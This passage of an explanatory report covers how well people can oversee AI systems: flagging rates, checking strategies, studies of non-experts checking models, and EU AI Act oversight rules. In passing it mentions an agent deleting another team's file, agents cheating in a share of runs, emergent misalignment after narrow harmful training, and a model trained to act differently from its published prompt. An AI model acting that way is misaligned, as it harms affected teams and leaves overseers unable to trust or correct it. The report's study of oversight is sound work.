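| Flags 80% of faulty and 20% of sound replies | 17 | 33 |
| Flags 60% of faulty and 7% of sound replies | 30 | 20 |

Because faults are rare, most flagged replies are sound, and these false alarms take up most of the overseer's time. Reducing the share of sound replies she flags from 20% to 7% therefore helps much more than raising the share of faulty replies she flags from 60% to 80%. An overseer who flags 40% of faulty replies and 20% of sound ones would score 0.60 for discrimination, about the same as the untrained people in the exam study by Steyvers and colleagues.

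An overseer who checks only flagged replies will never learn about the faults she failed to flag. If she used 20 of her 100 checks on random unflagged replies, she would find about 11 faults instead of about 14, but over ten batches of 1,000 she would find about five unflagged faults and could learn from them.

Faults also differ in how much harm they do. A 2% chance of a £10,000 mistake has an expected cost of £200, and a 20% chance of a £100 mistake has one of £20, so the overseer should check the less likely mistake first. She needs good calibration as well as the ability to rank replies by risk to make this comparison.

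### Noticing odd behaviour

People can notice unusual behaviour only if they know what is usual. If the café chatbot criticises a certain plan in 70% of runs, the chance that it will do so in three or fewer of ten runs is only about 1%, so that result is good reason to suspect that something has changed. Smaller changes take many more runs to detect. The overseer needs a record of the earlier rate more than skill at prediction, and a program can count the criticisms.

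People can recognise some bad behaviour without having predicted it. When an agent deletes a file that another team is using, anyone who reads the log and knows whose file it was can see that the agent did something wrong. Predicting such behaviour could even make it easier to overlook, because someone who expects an agent to cheat in 8% of runs will not be surprised when it does, and may come to treat cheating as normal. An overseer therefore needs a standard for what is acceptable as well as a prediction of what will happen.

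### Judging a system from its instructions

Anyone who approves a chatbot after reading its system prompt is relying entirely on prediction. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) argue in their opinion piece *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* that a system prompt is evidence of what its developer intends, not of what the model will do. An instruction to seek the truth could mean giving sources, stating uncertainty or rejecting false premises, and a regulator and a developer may understand it differently. A developer could also write a reassuring prompt while training the model further to behave differently.

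Neumann and colleagues still find prompts useful as a record of what a developer changed, when and why. They want developers to publish this record with tests of how each instruction affects the model's behaviour, and to repeat the tests after every update. Reading a prompt can also help an overseer decide what to test. Participants in Karny and colleagues' study could broadly tell which prompts would produce warmer chatbots, but apparently expected the chatbots to be more honest than they were, so instructions to be honest are a good place to start testing.

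### When equal prediction hides unequal oversight

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested whether explanations that help people predict an AI also help them make decisions with it. They simulated an AI that judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. It was right 75% of the time, and it explained each judgement either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

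In one experiment, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and the AI's explanation, which was either similar meals or a list of ingredients, and then predicted the AI's judgement. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In another experiment, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and judged the meals themselves. When the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time if they saw similar meals but only 48% if they saw ingredients, even though they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists.

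Measuring only prediction would have made the two kinds of explanation look equally good. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI, but can ignore it when making their own decisions. An overseer who predicts well in a training exercise may likewise stop thinking about the AI during real work.

The experiments compared explanations, not people, so they don't show whether the best predictors also caught the most errors. The participants weren't good predictors either. They knew the true fat content, so they could have been right 75% of the time by always predicting that the AI would answer correctly.

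An overseer must both choose a faulty output to check and see what is wrong with it:

faults caught = faulty outputs checked × chance of recognising a fault

In the example with 1,000 replies, the trained overseer checks about 14 faulty ones. She catches eight or nine of them if she recognises 63% of faults, and six or seven if she recognises 48%. Someone who picks replies at random but recognises every fault catches five. Training in prediction therefore loses much of its value if the overseer can't recognise faults.

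### Checking a model that knows more

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on whether non-experts can check a model's answers in subjects they don't know. Each question had two possible answers, and the subjects were law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The model's first answers were right 75% of the time.

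In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with the model and then gave final answers. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of things to look up.

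| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: before talking to the model | 55% |
| Experiment 1: after talking to the model | 69% |
| Experiment 1: after reading arguments for both answers and talking to the model | 73% |
| Experiment 2: model's answer and online research | 74% |
| Experiment 2: model's answer, list of things to look up and online research | 73% |
| Experiment 2: online research without AI (10 people) | 73% |

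None of these groups outperformed the model. In the first experiment, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's first answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got wrong about 100 questions that the model had answered correctly. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people found contradictions in its output or worked out the answer from its replies to different questions.

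People could tell to some extent when the model was wrong, since they moved only about half as far towards its wrong answers as towards its right ones. Those who had read arguments for both sides were correct more often when the model was wrong, but their probabilities were less accurate overall, with an average Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the others. Recchia and colleagues explain that the others trusted the model more, which helped because it was usually right.

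The clearest warning about oversight comes from the second experiment, in which people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after 20 minutes of research, even when the answers were wrong. The same happened in a group paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one that people verified may have made the conclusion seem more likely.

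Online sources may also have misled people about some questions, whatever they believed beforehand. The ten people who worked without AI could have helped to separate these explanations, but the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Its scores also varied much more than those of the other groups. Two people in it got 90% and 88% of the questions right, more than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others got only 50% and 58%. If seeing GPT-4's answers moves everyone's accuracy closer to GPT-4's own, it raises the scores of people who would do worse than GPT-4 without them and lowers the scores of those who would do better.

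Neither experiment trained people to predict the model. An overseer who had written down how likely GPT-4 was to be wrong about a Lojban translation might have searched harder for evidence against its answer, but would still have needed to understand the translation.

### Knowing how a system works

*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing how an AI writing assistant works helps people oversee it. The study included 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. Everyone then wrote a cover letter with the assistant. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

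The people who learned how the assistant worked understood it better and found it easier to use, but they let more mistakes into their letters. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6% contained a planted mistake, compared with 14.6% in the other group (p = 0.084). They also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters (p = 0.015), and their finished letters contained more language errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much.

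This result is fragile. The comparisons of accepted suggestions were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. English was the first language of 67% of the people who saw the short video but only 42% of those who saw the long one. After the researchers adjusted for first language, neither difference in accepted suggestions was statistically significant. In a pilot study with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction, with 11% faulty suggestions among those who learned how the system worked and 22% among the rest.

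Both groups avoided many of the faulty suggestions, which would have made up 40% of their choices if they had picked at random. They could do this by reading carefully, and the longer video contained nothing that would have helped them identify which suggestions had a mistake. The experiment therefore tests whether general knowledge about a system makes people more vigilant, not whether training in prediction does.

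### Whether experts predict better

Evidence from forecasts of research results suggests that organisations may not be able to leave predicting AI behaviour to people who study AI for a living. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 45 pairs of research ideas about language models. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds spent about nine minutes on each pair, judging which idea would work better, and 68% of the researchers had published on the topic. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. An AI system built for the task was right 64.4% of the time.

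With only 45 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the experts may be somewhat better than chance and the size of the AI system's lead is uncertain. Predicting which research idea will succeed also differs from predicting what a familiar chatbot will say. Researchers rarely get quick feedback on their predictions about research ideas, and Kahneman and Klein consider such feedback necessary for skilled intuition.

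Experts may also fail to foresee new kinds of behaviour, such as emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that safety experts surveyed before the experiments did not predict this, but it is a second-hand account and gives no figures.

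### Pooled judgements, automated predictors and tests

Organisations can combine several people's predictions, but this helps only if each person is better than chance. If five people are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, so is the majority. Combining predictions also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, such as assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for an AI.

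Pooling also takes time that people could spend on checking. In the example with 1,000 replies, five overseers who each checked a different 100 at random would find 25 faults between them, while one trained overseer with time for 100 checks would find 14. Asking five people for predictions therefore makes sense only if predicting is much quicker than checking.

A program can easily make thousands of predictions and can use information that people don't have. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a program that predicts emergent misalignment from a model's training data, which a user who sees only the finished chatbot can't access. The program has an AI model rate the data from 0 to 100 on several questions, such as whether the examples teach a coherent bad character or only isolated errors.

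Chance also limits how accurate automated predictors can be. In *TasteVal* (2026), AI models predicted the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The researchers ran 24 of the experiments nine times each to find out how much of the error was unavoidable. They estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an average error of at least 0.211 on their scale. An organisation that buys a program to flag risky outputs could use the same method to estimate how much of the program's error better software could remove.

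Testing the chatbot on the same café plans with and without mention of a sick parent is more reliable than anyone's prediction of how it will treat them, but someone first has to suspect that the parent's illness matters. Even an unreliable predictor can help with this, because checking a wrong suspicion takes only a few test runs.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules on human oversight and on AI literacy. Article 14 deals with oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and law enforcement. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

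- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output, or stop the system

Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 implicitly calls for some ability to predict, because overseers can't notice unexpected performance unless they expect something. They also need to be able to recognise a wrong output in order to override it.

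These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. A system of a type already on the market before the relevant date may be exempt until its design changes significantly. The law also lets the European Commission limit the oversight duties for some products if other EU laws protect people equally well.

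Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, and covers ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. It used to require organisations that provide or use AI to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. The European Union said it made the change because the old requirement was a burden on businesses, especially small ones. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, still advises companies to keep records of the measures they take.

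The Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition does not require people to be able to predict how a particular system will behave or find its errors. A company could meet its Article 4 duty with a general course, but trials of such courses give little reason to expect that staff will then know which answers to doubt.

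### Whether to train overseers

Supporters of training can point to research, cited by Rismani and colleagues, in which drivers who understood how adaptive cruise control works were better at overriding it when it was unsafe than drivers who knew only how to operate it. Practice at predicting an AI system can also be short. Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment learned to use an AI's stated confidence in about nine minutes, although the task was artificially easy. Checks guided by even a mediocre predictor find far more faults than the same number of random checks.

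The main argument against training is that it may increase confidence more than skill. A trained overseer may check less carefully, and her manager may decide that she needs to check fewer outputs. With 100 checks, the trained overseer in the example finds about 14 faults. If the manager cuts this to 36, she finds fewer than five, and the company would have done better with an untrained person making 100 random checks. Customers who hear that a trained person oversees the chatbot may also become less careful, although most of its faulty replies still reach them.

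The danger is greatest when a course ends without a test, because nobody then knows how many faults the overseer would miss. If she practises on the system she will oversee and takes a test on new cases, the employer can estimate how many she would miss and decide how many outputs she should check. The test should measure whether she flags the right outputs and whether she recognises the faults in them, and she should retake it after each major update. The employer would still need other safeguards against failures too rare to appear in the test, because even a good score would be little evidence that she would catch them.
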